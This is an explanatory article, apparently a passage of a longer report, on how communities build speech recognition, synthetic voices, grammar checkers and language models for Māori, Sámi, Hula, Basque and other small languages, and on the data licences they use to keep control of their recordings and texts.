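- Native Sound has four speakers born before 1930. Some took part in education, broadcasting or politics, while others spoke the more informal language of the home.
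- The contemporary Māori groups have equal numbers of men and women. Some learned Māori as children, for example in immersion schools, and others learned it later.
- The bilingual group has ten men and three women. Most of its recordings come from community meetings, where men do much of the public speaking.
- The New Zealand English group has four men and four women, because speech technology trained on other kinds of English often copes badly with the local accent.

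Native Sound comes first because its speakers mostly learned Māori without the influence of English at home. Te Hiku Media wants to restore that sound and regards the elders' vocabulary and rhythm as the standard learners should aspire to. Few such speakers are available to record, so a model trained on the speech that is easiest to collect would learn mainly from people with a different accent.

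Reporting results separately for elders also keeps other speakers' gains from hiding the elders' losses. If elders supplied 10% of the words in a test, their error rate could double from 10% to 20% while everyone else's fell from 12% to 10%, and the overall rate would still improve from 11.8% to 11%.

As the model improved on the elders' speech, it became slightly worse on contemporary first-language speakers and on bilingual speech. Duncan and colleagues consider this acceptable, but that is debatable because they also say that contemporary speakers and learners are the people most likely to use the technology. Someone dictating a message might prefer a model that favours present-day speech. Te Hiku Media's choice to prioritise elders' speech makes more sense for transcribing interviews with elders, and the project started with the archive.

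Te Taumata has gaps too. It overrepresents the dialect of the far north, and its bilingual part overrepresents men. A 10% error rate on this test may therefore not hold for a speaker from another region.

### What is wrong with FLEURS

FLEURS takes 2,009 sentences from FLoRes-101, a set of 3,001 Wikipedia sentences that professional translators put into 101 languages, and adds recordings of people reading them aloud. The main argument for this design is that having the same sentences in every language makes it easy to compare languages.

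Te Hiku Media's staff assessed the Māori sentences as they would a student's work and found grammatical mistakes typical of beginners and intermediate learners, English sentence structures and misplaced macrons. A translator had described heavy traffic as "taumaha", which means physically or emotionally heavy, although Māori has better words for congestion. Māori people appear in only four sentences, all about their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago. The language is formal throughout and little like conversation.

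The recordings have further problems. There appear to be only four speakers, two of whom pronounce Māori poorly, and some do not read the sentence correctly. Duncan and colleagues give an example that begins like this:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written sentence | I | ētahi | wā | ka | tino | hiahia | te | kaiako | kia | haere |
| What the speaker says | E | ētahi | wā | kia | tino | haehae | kē | kaiako | ki | haere |

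A system that transcribes the recording perfectly will produce the second row. FLEURS uses the first row as the correct answer, so it counts five substitutions in ten words, a word error rate of 50%. A system that guesses the intended sentence could score 0%, so on such recordings the test favors guessing over accurate transcription.

Duncan and colleagues do not say how many recordings contain misreadings, so it is unclear how much the misreadings distort the overall score, though a few would have little effect. The problems with vocabulary and style affect far more of the test, but FLEURS can still give some idea of how well a system transcribes formal Māori read aloud by these speakers.

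As Te Hiku Media's model got better at recognising the elders, its results on FLEURS got progressively worse. Duncan and colleagues suggest this could be because FLEURS contains no speech like the elders'. Another possible reason is that training on conversation may have made the model worse at long, formal sentences with foreign place names. Training on verbatim transcripts may also have taught it to write down readers' mistakes, which count as errors on FLEURS. Transcribing the FLEURS recordings as the speakers actually read them and scoring the models again would test this last explanation.

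A team using FLEURS to choose between versions would have kept an earlier model that was worse at recognising elders' speech. This is the best evidence that the choice of test can change which model a community uses.

### How does it compare with Whisper and MMS?

Duncan and colleagues tested two versions of Whisper, the Māori version of Meta's MMS and two versions of their own model on Te Taumata, and they chart the error rates together. They use the comparison mainly to guide their own development. They base their written argument on the improvement in recognising elders' speech and do not claim a particular margin over the larger models.

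Te Hiku Media's model probably has an advantage on this kind of speech, because it was trained on recordings much like those in the test, while OpenAI listed no transcribed Māori among Whisper's training data. The size of the advantage is harder to establish. ElevenLabs, a company that sells speech software, reports a word error rate of 36.5% for Whisper large-v3 on Māori in FLEURS, but that figure can't be fairly compared with Te Hiku Media's 10% because the two come from different tests.

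The same company advertises 15.6% on FLEURS for its own model, Scribe v1, and 42.3% for Google's Gemini Flash 2. These are a vendor's figures, but they suggest that a commercial model can do much better than Whisper on formal Māori. They are weak evidence of how well it would transcribe an elder's interview.

Spelling conventions could also favour Te Hiku Media, because the same people wrote the rules for its training transcripts and for Te Taumata. Another system could lose points just for writing numbers as words.

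Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku Media's chief executive, told Scoop (2024) that the large companies accept a much lower standard of Māori pronunciation and do not involve proficient speakers in building their tools. Neither test set directly measures these criticisms, since both are used to score transcripts and Jones is talking partly about synthetic speech.

### Can anyone check the figures?

Te Taumata is private, so outsiders cannot verify the fall from 27% to 10% or look for mistakes in the transcripts. This is a serious objection because the same organisation chose the speakers, wrote the transcripts, trained the model and reported the results. Duncan and colleagues also do not say whether other recordings of the 37 speakers appear in the training data. If they do, the model would have an advantage on the test that it would not have with new speakers.

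Te Hiku Media does not publish its test, Te Taumata, because it made the test primarily for its language community and wants to protect that community's sovereignty over it. The test consists of real people talking about their lives, including war and traditional remedies, and publishing it would give away some of the recordings the station exists to protect. Mahelona's *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022), a set of conference slides, compares taking data and putting it in Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of donated speech, to the way collectors once took artefacts for museums.

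Keeping a test set secret also stops developers from training on it, deliberately or through careless scraping, which would make their scores much less meaningful. Many AI developers keep some tests private for this reason. But a trusted outsider can still run a test that is withheld from training.

Duncan and colleagues say that others working on Māori speech recognition contact them to share tools and tests. Outsiders can also try the model on their own recordings. According to the University of Auckland Library, the Archive of Māori and Pacific Sound is working with Te Hiku Media to try its transcription tool on recordings of varying quality and in different regional dialects. Published error rates from that archive would be a better check than releasing Te Taumata, because they would show how the model performs on material its makers did not choose. The improvement on Te Hiku Media's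 own test is well described, but no one has independently replicated it yet.

### A Waikato voice from under eight hours of speech

Te Hiku Media has also made a synthetic voice, but it has a distinctly northern accent. University of Waikato's *A new reo Maori AI Voice* is the outline of a student project on what the tribes of Waikato or Maniapoto could do if they wanted a voice of their own. Kingsley Eng, then a master's student, built one with Te Taka Keegan, and IEEE Spectrum described the result in May 2026.

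The voice belongs to Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and language teacher who agreed to be recorded. Katipa first read passages from books, which produced four and a half hours of speech. Peter Keegan, a Māori linguist and Te Taka Keegan's brother, then supplied sentences and words, some very rare, to fill gaps. After cleaning, the team had 7 hours and 45 minutes of speech. Speech synthesis can work with so little because it has to learn only one voice, recorded in good conditions, whereas a recogniser has to transcribe many people's speech, often over background noise.

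Eng tried both ordinary letters and phonemes, which represent the sounds of a word, as input to the model. Phonemes worked far better. In Māori, "keke" (cake), "kēkē" (armpit) and "kekē" (to creak) differ only in vowel length, and "wh" is usually pronounced "f". With letters alone, the model has to learn such rules from the recordings. Eng instead adapted Māori pronunciation rules from eSpeak NG, a free text-to-speech program, so the model had them from the start. The team then compared three open-source designs and chose Piper, which gave the best results and can run offline on a local machine.

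The Waikato voice had a word error rate of 6.78%. For synthetic speech, testers usually get this figure by having a recogniser transcribe the voice and comparing the transcript with the original text, so the score also depends on the recogniser. *Development of Community-Oriented Text-to-Speech Models for Māori ‘Avaiki Nui (Cook Islands Māori)* reports a word error rate of 18% for recordings of a human speaker and 42.7% for the better of two synthetic voices. The recogniser made errors even on human speech, so the 42.7% cannot all be blamed on the synthetic voice. IEEE Spectrum gives no equivalent human figure for the Waikato voice, and its 6.78% is not comparable with the 10% for Te Hiku Media's recogniser.

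The team also asked 68 fluent speakers to say which recordings were human and which were synthetic. They were right 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This result would be expected if they could tell in 30% of cases and guessed in the rest. Some were relatives of Katipa and knew her voice well, which makes the synthetic voice's performance more impressive. The test measured how natural the voice sounded but not whether it pronounced words correctly. A professional evaluator of Māori rated pronunciation separately during development.

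Google paid for part of the work with a gift that had no conditions and gave the company no ownership. The University of Waikato says the offer was unsolicited. Keegan does not want to depend on such help. In Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI* (2026), he says that Māori language and knowledge are "too important to hand over".

Keegan is discussing guardianship of the voice model with Katipa's three tribes, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, instead of publishing it. The software is free and the method can be repeated for other dialects. Catalyst IT, a company in Wellington, donated hosting and computing power for a year, but somebody will have to pay for them when the year ends.

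### Languages with only a few speakers

Neither Māori project would transfer easily to a language with a dozen elderly speakers. First Languages AI Reality (FLAIR), an indigenous-led project in North America, is trying to build speech recognition for such languages. Its leaders are Michael Running Wolf, a former engineer on Amazon's Alexa, and Caroline Running Wolf, who researches technology for language revival.

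One of their partners is the Makah Tribe in Washington State, which had only 16 speakers of its language when Khoury College of Computer Sciences' *From Atari games to AR/VR, Michael Running Wolf is revitalizing indigenous languages* described the work. To match the 300 hours of Te Hiku Media's campaign, each speaker would have to record almost 19 hours, compared with about seven minutes per person in New Zealand. Training a recogniser for a new language typically takes hundreds of hours of speech, according to the Quebec AI institute Mila's project page, *First Languages AI Reality*. FLAIR's main technical aim is to reduce that requirement drastically.

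FLAIR's approach to control differs somewhat from Te Hiku Media's. FLAIR plans to release its tools openly, while each community keeps its data and the rights to it. *Reclaiming Indigenous Voices* describes an app that FLAIR designed so that people can record their ancestral language without giving up control of the recordings. This division makes sense if the method is useful to everyone and the recordings are what a community most needs to protect, but it works less well if a released model contains much of what it learned from those recordings.

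FLAIR has yet to show how well its method works. Running Wolf and Running Wolf (2024), in *Prospects and pitfalls in using Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Algonquian revitalization*, say that it greatly reduces the data needed, but they don't report hours of data or error rates. In October 2026 SFU News reported that FLAIR was working with the Makah, the Gwich'in and Kwakwaka'wakw in Canada, and the Yawanawá in Brazil. Community members and language experts first develop a curriculum, then the community collects and checks recordings with matching text, and then FLAIR trains a model. This order makes sense because the lessons help people learn the language even if the recogniser works poorly. But because training comes last, the claim about needing less data is still unproven.

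In another Vancouver Island project, Geng, Littell and colleagues trained a speech recogniser for SENĆOŦEN on only about four hours of audio (*Supporting SENĆOŦEN Language Documentation Efforts with Automatic Speech Recognition*, 2025). Canada's National Research Council collaborated on the work with the W̱SÁNEĆ School Board, which serves the language's own community. The word error rate was 19.34%, although 57% of the words in the test had not appeared in training. Many errors were minor ones involving a cedilla, a small mark on a letter. Ignoring these reduced the rate to 14.32% overall and 26.48% on the unseen words.

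In *Applying Automatic Speech Recognition to Indigenous Language Documentation*, Jiang obtained a word error rate of 50% with only 26 minutes of speech in Hul'q'umi'num', a related language. The character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, was 11.1%. The word error rate is higher because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. If letters went wrong independently 11.1% of the time, about half of all six-letter words would contain a mistake.

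Such a transcript is far too poor to publish, but correcting it may still take a fluent speaker less time than typing every word. That depends on the kind of errors. A missing accent takes a moment to correct, while a plausible but wrong word can mean listening to the recording again. A community would learn more about the model's usefulness by timing fluent speakers with and without its drafts than by looking at its error rate.

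## How do communities build text tools and language models?

Someone who knows a language's grammar can build a spelling checker or translation program by writing the grammar as rules for a computer to follow, without training it on examples. A group at UiT The Arctic University of Norway, in Tromsø, has been doing this for the Sámi languages for about twenty years. Communities without such a group often ask volunteers to write example sentences for a program to learn from. A few communities with more money and text have adapted a large general model.

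### Writing the grammar by hand

The Tromsø group uses finite-state morphology to describe single words. A linguist lists the stems, the endings each stem can take and the sound changes between them, and a program turns the list into a network of paths. A string of letters is a valid word if it follows a path from start to finish.

To check words in context, the group uses rules in a system called Constraint Grammar. *Exploring Limitations and Risks of LLM-Based Grammatical Error Correction for Indigenous Languages* (Pirinen and Wiechetek, 2025) gives a typical case, in which a rule finds "I" with a third-person singular verb, as in "I goes", marks the mismatch, explains it and suggests "I go".

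This method needs little text because one rule covers every word of its type, including forms that nobody has put online. *Can advances in NLP lead to worse results for Uralic languages* (Pirinen, 2025) reports that Finnish, a relative of Sámi, has thousands of forms per word on average. A model that learns only from text will see many of these forms rarely or never.

The Sámi languages also have very little text for training models. In *The Ethical Question*, Wiechetek, Pirinen and colleagues (2024) counted 35 million words of North Sámi and 2 million of South Sámi, which has about 500 speakers. They knew of no usable large language model built on less text than the 2.7 billion words available for Icelandic.

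The available text contains many mistakes. An earlier survey that they cite found spelling errors in 9% of South Sámi words, compared with 0.65% in Icelandic. At that rate, a 20-word South Sámi sentence would have almost two errors on average, but they also report that only 13.4% of the sentences in their South Sámi collection contain a misspelling that is not a real word. The two figures are hard to reconcile, so the true rate is uncertain.

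Even if the spelling in its training text is corrected, a model can still learn unidiomatic grammar. The idiomatic South Sámi for "I have red trousers" is literally "mine are red trousers", but many writers copy the Norwegian or Swedish pattern and use a verb meaning "own". If the copied pattern is more common in the training text, a model will use it more often. A linguist writing rules can instead follow the language's own experts.

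The group still collects text to develop its tools. The newspaper Ávvir donated every issue since 1996. Most writers were willing to share their work if the group used it only to develop tools and did not publish it in full, so the group keeps copyrighted texts in a closed part of the collection. The tools are open, and according to Moshagen and colleagues, translators, teachers and software companies use them widely.

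Rule-based tools mainly require years of work by a few specialists. Ordinary speakers give little extra time, since they have already written the texts. But very few people can write the rules, and Pirinen and Wiechetek ask whether a single North Sámi computational linguist should spend time writing rules, marking errors in texts or giving feedback to a chatbot. They favour rules but call the question open. Finished rules can also save other work. In *How to Create Treebanks without Human Annotators*, Wiechetek, Pirinen and Kappfjell use them to label the structure of South Sámi sentences because so few people are available to do it by hand.

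A rule-based checker can't draft a letter or answer a question. It finds only the errors that somebody foresaw, and it may flag an unfamiliar name as a misspelling.

### ChatGPT against the Sámi grammar checker

Pirinen and Wiechetek tested the group's checker, GramDivvun, against ChatGPT on 101 North Sámi sentences that they had marked up by hand. Some sentences were correct and others had one or more errors. The study focused on four types of error: adjective forms, subject-verb agreement, noun cases, and compounds written as one word instead of two. The researchers used both systems as they were, and asked ChatGPT in English to correct the grammar.

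A correction counted only if the system marked exactly the right stretch of text and suggested exactly the right replacement. Precision is the share of a system's corrections that were right, and recall is the share of the real errors that it fixed. The F0.5 score combines them but gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

| | Precision (P) | Recall (R) | F0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
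| GramDivvun | 58% | 60% | 0.58 |
| ChatGPT | 17% | 13% | 0.16 |

About five in six of ChatGPT's corrections were wrong. It changed "dáinnalágiin" (in this way), which should be two words, to "dáidnalaččat", which is not a word. In a sentence about some consultants dealing with manuscripts, it replaced "manuscripts" with "children". It also "corrected" "heivehit" to the same word. GramDivvun correctly split "dáinnalágiin" into two words, but it changed the name Hijiri to Hiiri. Both systems missed an agreement error in the sentence about manuscripts.

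GramDivvun's 58% isn't very good either, since four in ten of its corrections were wrong. The test also probably favoured it. Pirinen and Wiechetek belong to the group that makes GramDivvun, and they chose common types of error, which a rule writer is likely to have covered. They list only 27 errors of the four types, so a single error could change the recall by almost four points. None of this seems enough to explain a gap of more than 40 points. But ChatGPT changed a good deal even before they had finished the article, and the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

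More text would not necessarily have solved the problem. In May 2025, Pirinen ran a similar test on a translation of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* into Finnish, a language with billions of words of text. Of the words that the rule-based checker omorfi flagged, 42% were real spelling errors, compared with 7% for Google Docs and 5% for ChatGPT. Google Docs flagged about 600 words in the 70-page book, many of them correct compounds or words with several endings. ChatGPT began repeating itself partway through, so its figure is less reliable. The test used one old book and one native speaker's judgement, but it suggests that statistical checkers have trouble with such words even when text is plentiful.

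### Giving the rules to a language model

Pirinen and Wiechetek suggest a hybrid in which a language model would use the Sámi rules much as it now uses a calculator. *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages in the Prompt* (Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) tried a similar approach with Komi-Zyrian, Moksha, Erzya and Udmurt, four relatives of Finnish spoken in Russia. The Tromsø group's infrastructure includes word analysers and dictionaries for all four.

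The researchers had Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, translate 68 sentences from each of four languages into English, and a linguist judged whether each translation kept the meaning. The model kept the meaning of 13 of the 272 sentences without help, 43 when the prompt included an analysis of every word, and 55 when the model could look words up itself.

The dictionaries mattered most. The Udmurt dictionary has no English side, so the prompt contained grammatical analyses without English meanings, and the number of acceptable translations stayed at four. Even in the best result, only 20% of sentences were translated acceptably. The rules can help a model read a language it barely knows, but Chelombitko and Hämäläinen found that translating into the four languages never worked, with or without the rules. Nearly a quarter of those outputs were in some other language, and 13% repeated themselves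 endlessly. The study tested only open models of modest size, and a larger one might do better.

### Sentences from volunteers

Hula has about 10,000 speakers in Papua New Guinea. After members of a Hula WhatsApp group discussed whether AI could speed up Bible translation, a member with a technical background built a website to collect translations. Olewale, Merx and Vylomova (2026) report in *Vavanagi* that 77 translators and four reviewers have produced 12,124 pairs of English and Hula sentences.

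An administrator loads English sentences, a translator writes each one in Hula and can add a recording, and a reviewer approves the translation or sends it back with comments. The reviewers, who are the administrators of the WhatsApp language group, approved 91% of sentences on the first attempt. This could mean that the translations were good, that the sentences were easy (half had eight words or fewer), or that the reviewers were lenient. Having two reviewers judge the same sentences independently would help show which explanation is right.

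City members with more money pay into a prize fund, and village translators receive 0.10 kina per sentence, roughly two US cents. At that rate, the whole collection would cost about 1,200 kina. The technology cost less than $20. If a sentence takes a minute to translate, the collection took around 200 hours, or under three hours per translator. Reviewers have more work, with about 3,000 sentences each.

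The Hula community started, designed and runs the project, and governs its data. Olewale and colleagues place it at the top of their own five-level scale of community involvement and believe it is the first such project for a language of this size. However, the data is stored in Firebase, Google's cloud database, so the community has control but not possession in the OCAP sense. The project has not yet trained a translation model, so there is no score to show how useful the sentences are.

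GhanaNLP is larger and more professional. It is a volunteer group, but Google funded its data and it paid its translators. *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (Gyamfi, Azunre and colleagues, 2026) describes 41,513 sentence pairs: 14,875 in Twi, 11,652 in Ga and about 5,000 each in Fante, Kusaal and Ewe. GhanaNLP staff reviewed samples by hand and sometimes consulted native speakers about dialect. Anyone may use the data for non-commercial purposes, but companies need GhanaNLP's written permission. This gives control to an organisation of Ghanaian language technologists, which is not quite the same as giving it to the speakers of each language.

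GhanaNLP took sentences in Ghanaian languages from Wikipedia, books and other existing sources and paid translators to put them into English, so the text written specially for its data is mostly English. A bad machine-translated sentence in the Twi Wikipedia could have entered the data this way, although a paid translator would have had a good chance of noticing it. Vavanagi worked in the other direction, starting with English sentences.

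GhanaNLP's only translation result is a 15% improvement in BLEU score over a model trained on its unfiltered data. Gyamfi and colleagues don't give the scores or say whether 15% means points or a proportion, so the result shows that filtering helped but not how well the model translates. Their filtering figures are also inconsistent, because they report rejecting 32.1% of about 90,000 candidate sentences, but keeping 41,513 would mean rejecting about 54%.

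Masakhane, founded in 2019, is a network of researchers across Africa. It works at a larger scale than either project, though not with more data per language. Gyamfi and colleagues describe its first translation models, which covered more than 30 African languages and used public web text and translations by volunteers. A later news dataset from the network has between 1,466 and 7,838 sentence pairs in each of 16 languages. *A Few Thousand Translations Go A Long Way!*, the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that a model with broad pretraining can learn a lot from a small amount of good data. If so, Vavanagi's 12,124 pairs may be enough for a useful first translator. Masakhane also runs a website where people can try its models and send feedback, so some quality checking continues after release.

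### An open model for Basque

Basque is a minority language in Spain and France, but the Basque regional government and a university have put money into AI. HiTZ, a research centre at the University of the Basque Country, builds and openly releases a family of models called Latxa. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) describe how they turned Latxa into a chatbot.

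They started from the version of Llama 3.1, Meta's freely downloadable model, that already follows instructions in English. They trained it further on 4.3 million Basque documents, mixed with English instructions and answers that Llama had generated, so that it would still work as a chatbot. They tried 17 training recipes on a small model, then used one of them, which included no Basque instructions, to train the final model with 70 billion parameters. In the small models, Basque text made by far the biggest difference, raising accuracy by up to 12 points.

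The researchers then asked Basque speakers to compare models. Over 14 days, about 1,680 people submitted their own prompts and made 12,890 choices between pairs of answers, an average of just under eight each. Prizes encouraged people to take part but also attracted some who clicked through carelessly, and the organisers banned them.

| | Llama 3.1 70B | Latxa 70B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
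| Basque language exams | 43.6 | 68.0 | 74.3 | 81.6 |
| Knowledge of the Basque Country | 53.5 | 77.7 | 74.8 | 80.5 |
| General knowledge, asked in Basque | 83.5 | 87.4 | 91.0 | 93.5 |
| Speakers' rating of the language | not tested | 1083 | 1093 | 1082 |
| Speakers' overall rating | not tested | 1141 | 1188 | 1153 |

The speakers rated Latxa's Basque about as good as the commercial models', but preferred GPT-4o's answers overall. Its 47-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons on the usual scale for such ratings. Training on Basque text raised scores by 24 points on questions about the Basque Country but by only 4 on general knowledge, which suggests that the text supplied local facts as well as grammar.

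Both commercial models date from 2024, and the companies have all released newer ones since. HiTZ released Latxa 3 in November 2026. Berria's *Latxa 3*, an article in the Basque newspaper's section for schools, reports that the model can read images, use up-to-date information and translate into 21 languages, and that it already had over 4,000 registered users. The article puts it on a par with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Aranberri Monasterio (2026) disagrees in *Zertarako nahi dugu Latxa?* (What do we want Latxa for?), writing that it does not match the best versions of ChatGPT or Claude on many tasks. She blames the shortage of Basque text and the difference in resources between a university centre and Silicon Valley. Her view seems more plausible, because the 2024 commercial models already outperformed the 2025 Latxa on most tests.

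She still thinks Latxa is worth having, partly because it means Basque speakers don't always have to rely on Californian companies for a decent answer. That reason would hold even if Latxa never caught up. Latxa is only partly independent, though, because it began as Meta's Llama, and a small 2026 version starts from the Chinese model Qwen3.5. According to *Latxa Qwen3.5 4B*, a page by Featherless AI, which hosts the model, the adaptation added 26.8 points on the Basque exams and 22.1 on local knowledge.

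It's also unclear how much a specially trained Basque model helps with each task. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared two Basque systems that can read images, one built on Latxa and the other on ordinary Llama. Native speakers rated answers to 199 prompts, and the two systems were comparable in 54% of cases. The study concluded that a good Basque image model does not need to be built on a Basque-trained model.

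Building Latxa took little of most speakers' time because the text already existed. But several of its sources come from Common Crawl, so this public project also relies partly on scraped data. The project mainly needed computing power. *Latxa euskarazko hizkuntza-eredua* (Pérez, Etxaniz and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the largest early version on one graphics processor would have taken 180 weeks, so the team used 256 at once on a European supercomputer. EuroHPC JU's *Improving the linguistic proficiency of the public open LLM for Basque* lists a further grant of 129,621 node hours from February 2026. Languages like Hula lack both the text and this kind of public support.

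### Icelandic

Icelandic is a national language, not a minority one, but it has few speakers and a lot of public language technology. The Icelandic model IceBERT is an encoder, which analyses text but does not write it. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) compares IceBERT with new encoders trained on open data and with mmBERT, a model for very many languages.

mmBERT was close to IceBERT at labelling parts of speech and finding names. It was much worse at judging whether a sentence was grammatical, scoring 50.1 against 73.6 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. When the researchers gave mmBERT an Icelandic vocabulary and trained it on 11 billion Icelandic tokens, it was no longer significantly worse than IceBERT at anything and became better at finding errors. So a general model can catch up, but it needed a good deal of Icelandic to do so.

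*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) compares local systems with leading general models on translation from English into Icelandic. Erlendur, from the Icelandic company Miðeind, came fourth, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 and ahead of Claude 4. A much smaller system from the Árni Magnússon Institute, a public research body, came thirteenth. The scores are automatic, and some came from GPT-4.1, which was also one of the systems ranked.

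### Fewer errors, or different priorities?

The best evidence that human authorship reduces errors comes from test sets. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) had three Icelandic linguists check samples from twelve Icelandic tests and label each item valid, flawed or severely flawed. The linguists found no valid items among 250 from HellaSwag, a machine-translated test of common sense. In a machine-translated science test, 20% of items were valid. In WinoGrande, which people had translated and adapted to Iceland, none of the 109 items was severely flawed.

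The comparison is partly circular, because the linguists' definition of "severely flawed" included poor machine translation. A model might still answer a badly translated question correctly, so not every flaw affects the scores, but some clearly do. In one reading test, the right answer was the country Turkey, but the Icelandic text used the word for the bird. Its makers said fluent experts had translated the test without machine translation, which Ingimundarson and colleagues doubt. Translations evidently need checking even when fluent speakers are hired to write them.

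None of these studies isolates the effect of community authorship. GramDivvun beat ChatGPT, but GramDivvun uses rules and ChatGPT uses a neural network. Latxa improved on Llama because it was trained on more Basque text. HiTZ has published that text, so an outside company could train on it and might get the same gain. A fair test would be to train two copies of the same translation model, one on sentences that speakers wrote and checked and the other on the same number of scraped sentences, and ask speakers to judge the translations without knowing which copy produced them.

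The projects' priorities differ in how they treat borrowed words, mixed language and dialect forms. Vavanagi's reviewers noticed many words borrowed from Tok Pisin, a national language of Papua New Guinea, such as "ketolo" for kettle, and took them as a record of how the village now speaks. GhanaNLP removed thousands of Ga sentences that mixed in English or Akan, along with 3,000 that it classed as urban slang. A translator trained on its data might therefore do well on a test of standard Ga but badly with a young person in Accra. The Tromsø group's checker, which Sámi institutions asked for, marks "livčče", a form from some North Sámi dialects, as a mistake because the written standard does not use it.

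## What do community data licences allow and forbid?

GhanaNLP lets anyone use its sentences for non-commercial work but makes companies ask first, while HiTZ has published its Basque text for anyone to train on. Each group set its terms in a licence, which is a data owner's permission for others to use the data. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) cites a seventeenth-century English judgment that a licence transfers no property and only makes lawful what would otherwise be unlawful. A licence therefore has force only where the owner could have refused permission. The power to refuse use of a dataset can come from copyright, data protection law, contracts, confidentiality or technical locks on the files.

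### The Creative Commons baseline

People who share African datasets typically use standard licences from Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation whose terms anyone can adopt. Three of its options matter most here:

- CC0: the owner gives up all rights, as far as the law allows. Anyone may use the data for anything, without giving credit.
- CC BY: anyone may copy, change and distribute the data for any purpose, including a commercial one. In return, as the World Bank explains in its own data terms, users must credit the source and indicate any changes.
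- CC BY-SA: the terms are the same as for CC BY, but anyone who shares an adapted version must release it under the same licence. Lawyers call this condition share-alike.

Creative Commons licences are irrevocable. A community that releases data under CC BY and later regrets it can stop distributing the data, but it cannot withdraw permission from people who already have copies.

Masakhane, the African research network, used CC BY for three of the four projects that Okorie and Omino examine, and CC BY-SA for the fourth. Dataset makers do not always choose the licence. In *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, Tarkowski (2026) reports Okorie's complaint that funders of African datasets typically require release under CC0.

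Creative Commons also has a non-commercial option, but Okorie and Omino point out that users are unsure what counts as commercial. The option would also stop both Google and a start-up in Nairobi from selling a product built with the data.

### Why equal terms might be unfair

Okorie teaches law at the University of Pretoria in South Africa, and Omino works at Strathmore University in Kenya. Like Te Hiku Media, they object that equal terms favour whoever has the most resources. They illustrate this with a story based on conversations with African researchers. In it, four friends and their collaborators spend months building a dataset in 20 African languages, and their funder releases it under CC0. A global technology company then uses the dataset to make a translation tool and charges more than local schools, start-ups and the contributors can afford.

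A company that copies a dataset doesn't stop the start-up from using it, so this argument also depends on speed. Tarkowski argues that a large company can combine the data with everything else it has and sell a product before a local developer has raised the money to begin. By then, the local developer may have no customers left.

That could well happen, but Tarkowski and the two lawyers do not measure how often it does. The story also depends on the company charging a high price. If the tool had been cheap or free, many speakers would have gained from the open licence, though the local start-up would still have lost.

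Okorie and Omino find legal support in *Blind SA*, a 2022 case in South Africa's Constitutional Court. The court held that copyright law could not require people with visual disabilities to get permission for accessible books, because they do not have the same access to books as everyone else. The case supports treating people in different positions differently. But the court removed a restriction on a disadvantaged group, whereas Okorie and Omino want to add one for an advantaged group, so their proposal needs a further argument.

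The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US research institute, quotes an Igbo saying that expresses the complaint: people always recommend sharing when the property isn't theirs.

### Kaitiakitanga: asking the guardian

Te Hiku Media has written a version of its Kaitiakitanga (Māori for "guardianship") licence for each of several products, and all of them grant very few rights in advance. Anyone who wants access has to satisfy Te Hiku Media that their intentions fit tikanga, or Māori custom.

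The broadest version covers Papa Reo, the service that lets other developers use the station's speech tools. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* extends guardianship from the data to the models derived from it, and then to the tools made from those models. Kukutai lists what users must agree not to do with the service:

- carry out surveillance
- track people
- build Māori corpora, meaning collections of text or speech
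- mine Māori data
- do anything else that is inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty.

Without the ban on building corpora, someone could use the service to get around the protection of the archive. They could feed it thousands of hours of Māori radio, keep the transcripts, and train a rival recogniser on the paired audio and text, without ever asking for the station's own recordings. The *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers Te Hiku Media's transcription tool Kaituhi, similarly treats any attempt to build Māori datasets or language models with the tool as a direct violation.

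The ban probably also covers people the station would like to help. On a plain reading, a Māori linguist would need permission to use Kaituhi to transcribe old interviews and assemble them into a research collection.

The last item on Kukutai's list is the vaguest, because a developer can't know in advance everything that Te Hiku Media might consider inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty. It can work for an online service, since the station can discuss a project with its developer and cut off access if necessary. It would be harder to apply to a dataset that thousands of strangers had downloaded.

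The licences also cover recordings that users supply. People who upload recordings to Kaituhi or send them through Papa Reo remain the guardians of that data, and they decide whether Te Hiku Media may use it to improve the service. The station's pronunciation app, Rongo, processes speech on the user's phone and sends nothing back unless the user chooses to share a recording. But according to Te Hiku Media, users who share one make the station the guardian of the recording, their scores in the app and their progress through the lessons. The station may use this data to improve its models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation, but only for purposes that fit its values and the revival of the language.

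Te Hiku Media says it will keep changing the Papa Reo licence. Users therefore have to rely more on a continuing relationship with the station than they would under CC BY, whose terms for a given copy stay the same.

Nobody else may adopt the Kaitiakitanga licence without approval from the station Te Hiku Media. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* describes how a New Zealand government innovation team asked the station for permission to apply the licence to cultural material it had helped create. The team kept using standard open licences for its ordinary code and content. Te Hiku Media also publishes a guide for communities that want to write their own guardianship licence.

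Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* explains that the organisation's small team cannot answer every request and gives priority to indigenous communities and people committed to supporting them. Other applicants may wait a long time, even if Te Hiku Media has no objection to their plans.

### NOODL: different terms for different countries

NOODL grants permission in advance, as a Creative Commons licence does, but requires more of users in rich countries. Okorie, Omino and their colleagues wrote it in 2024 and launched it that September at a workshop in Dakar. The Mozilla Foundation and Meta helped to fund the work, although the licence is meant to make large AI companies such as Meta give something back.

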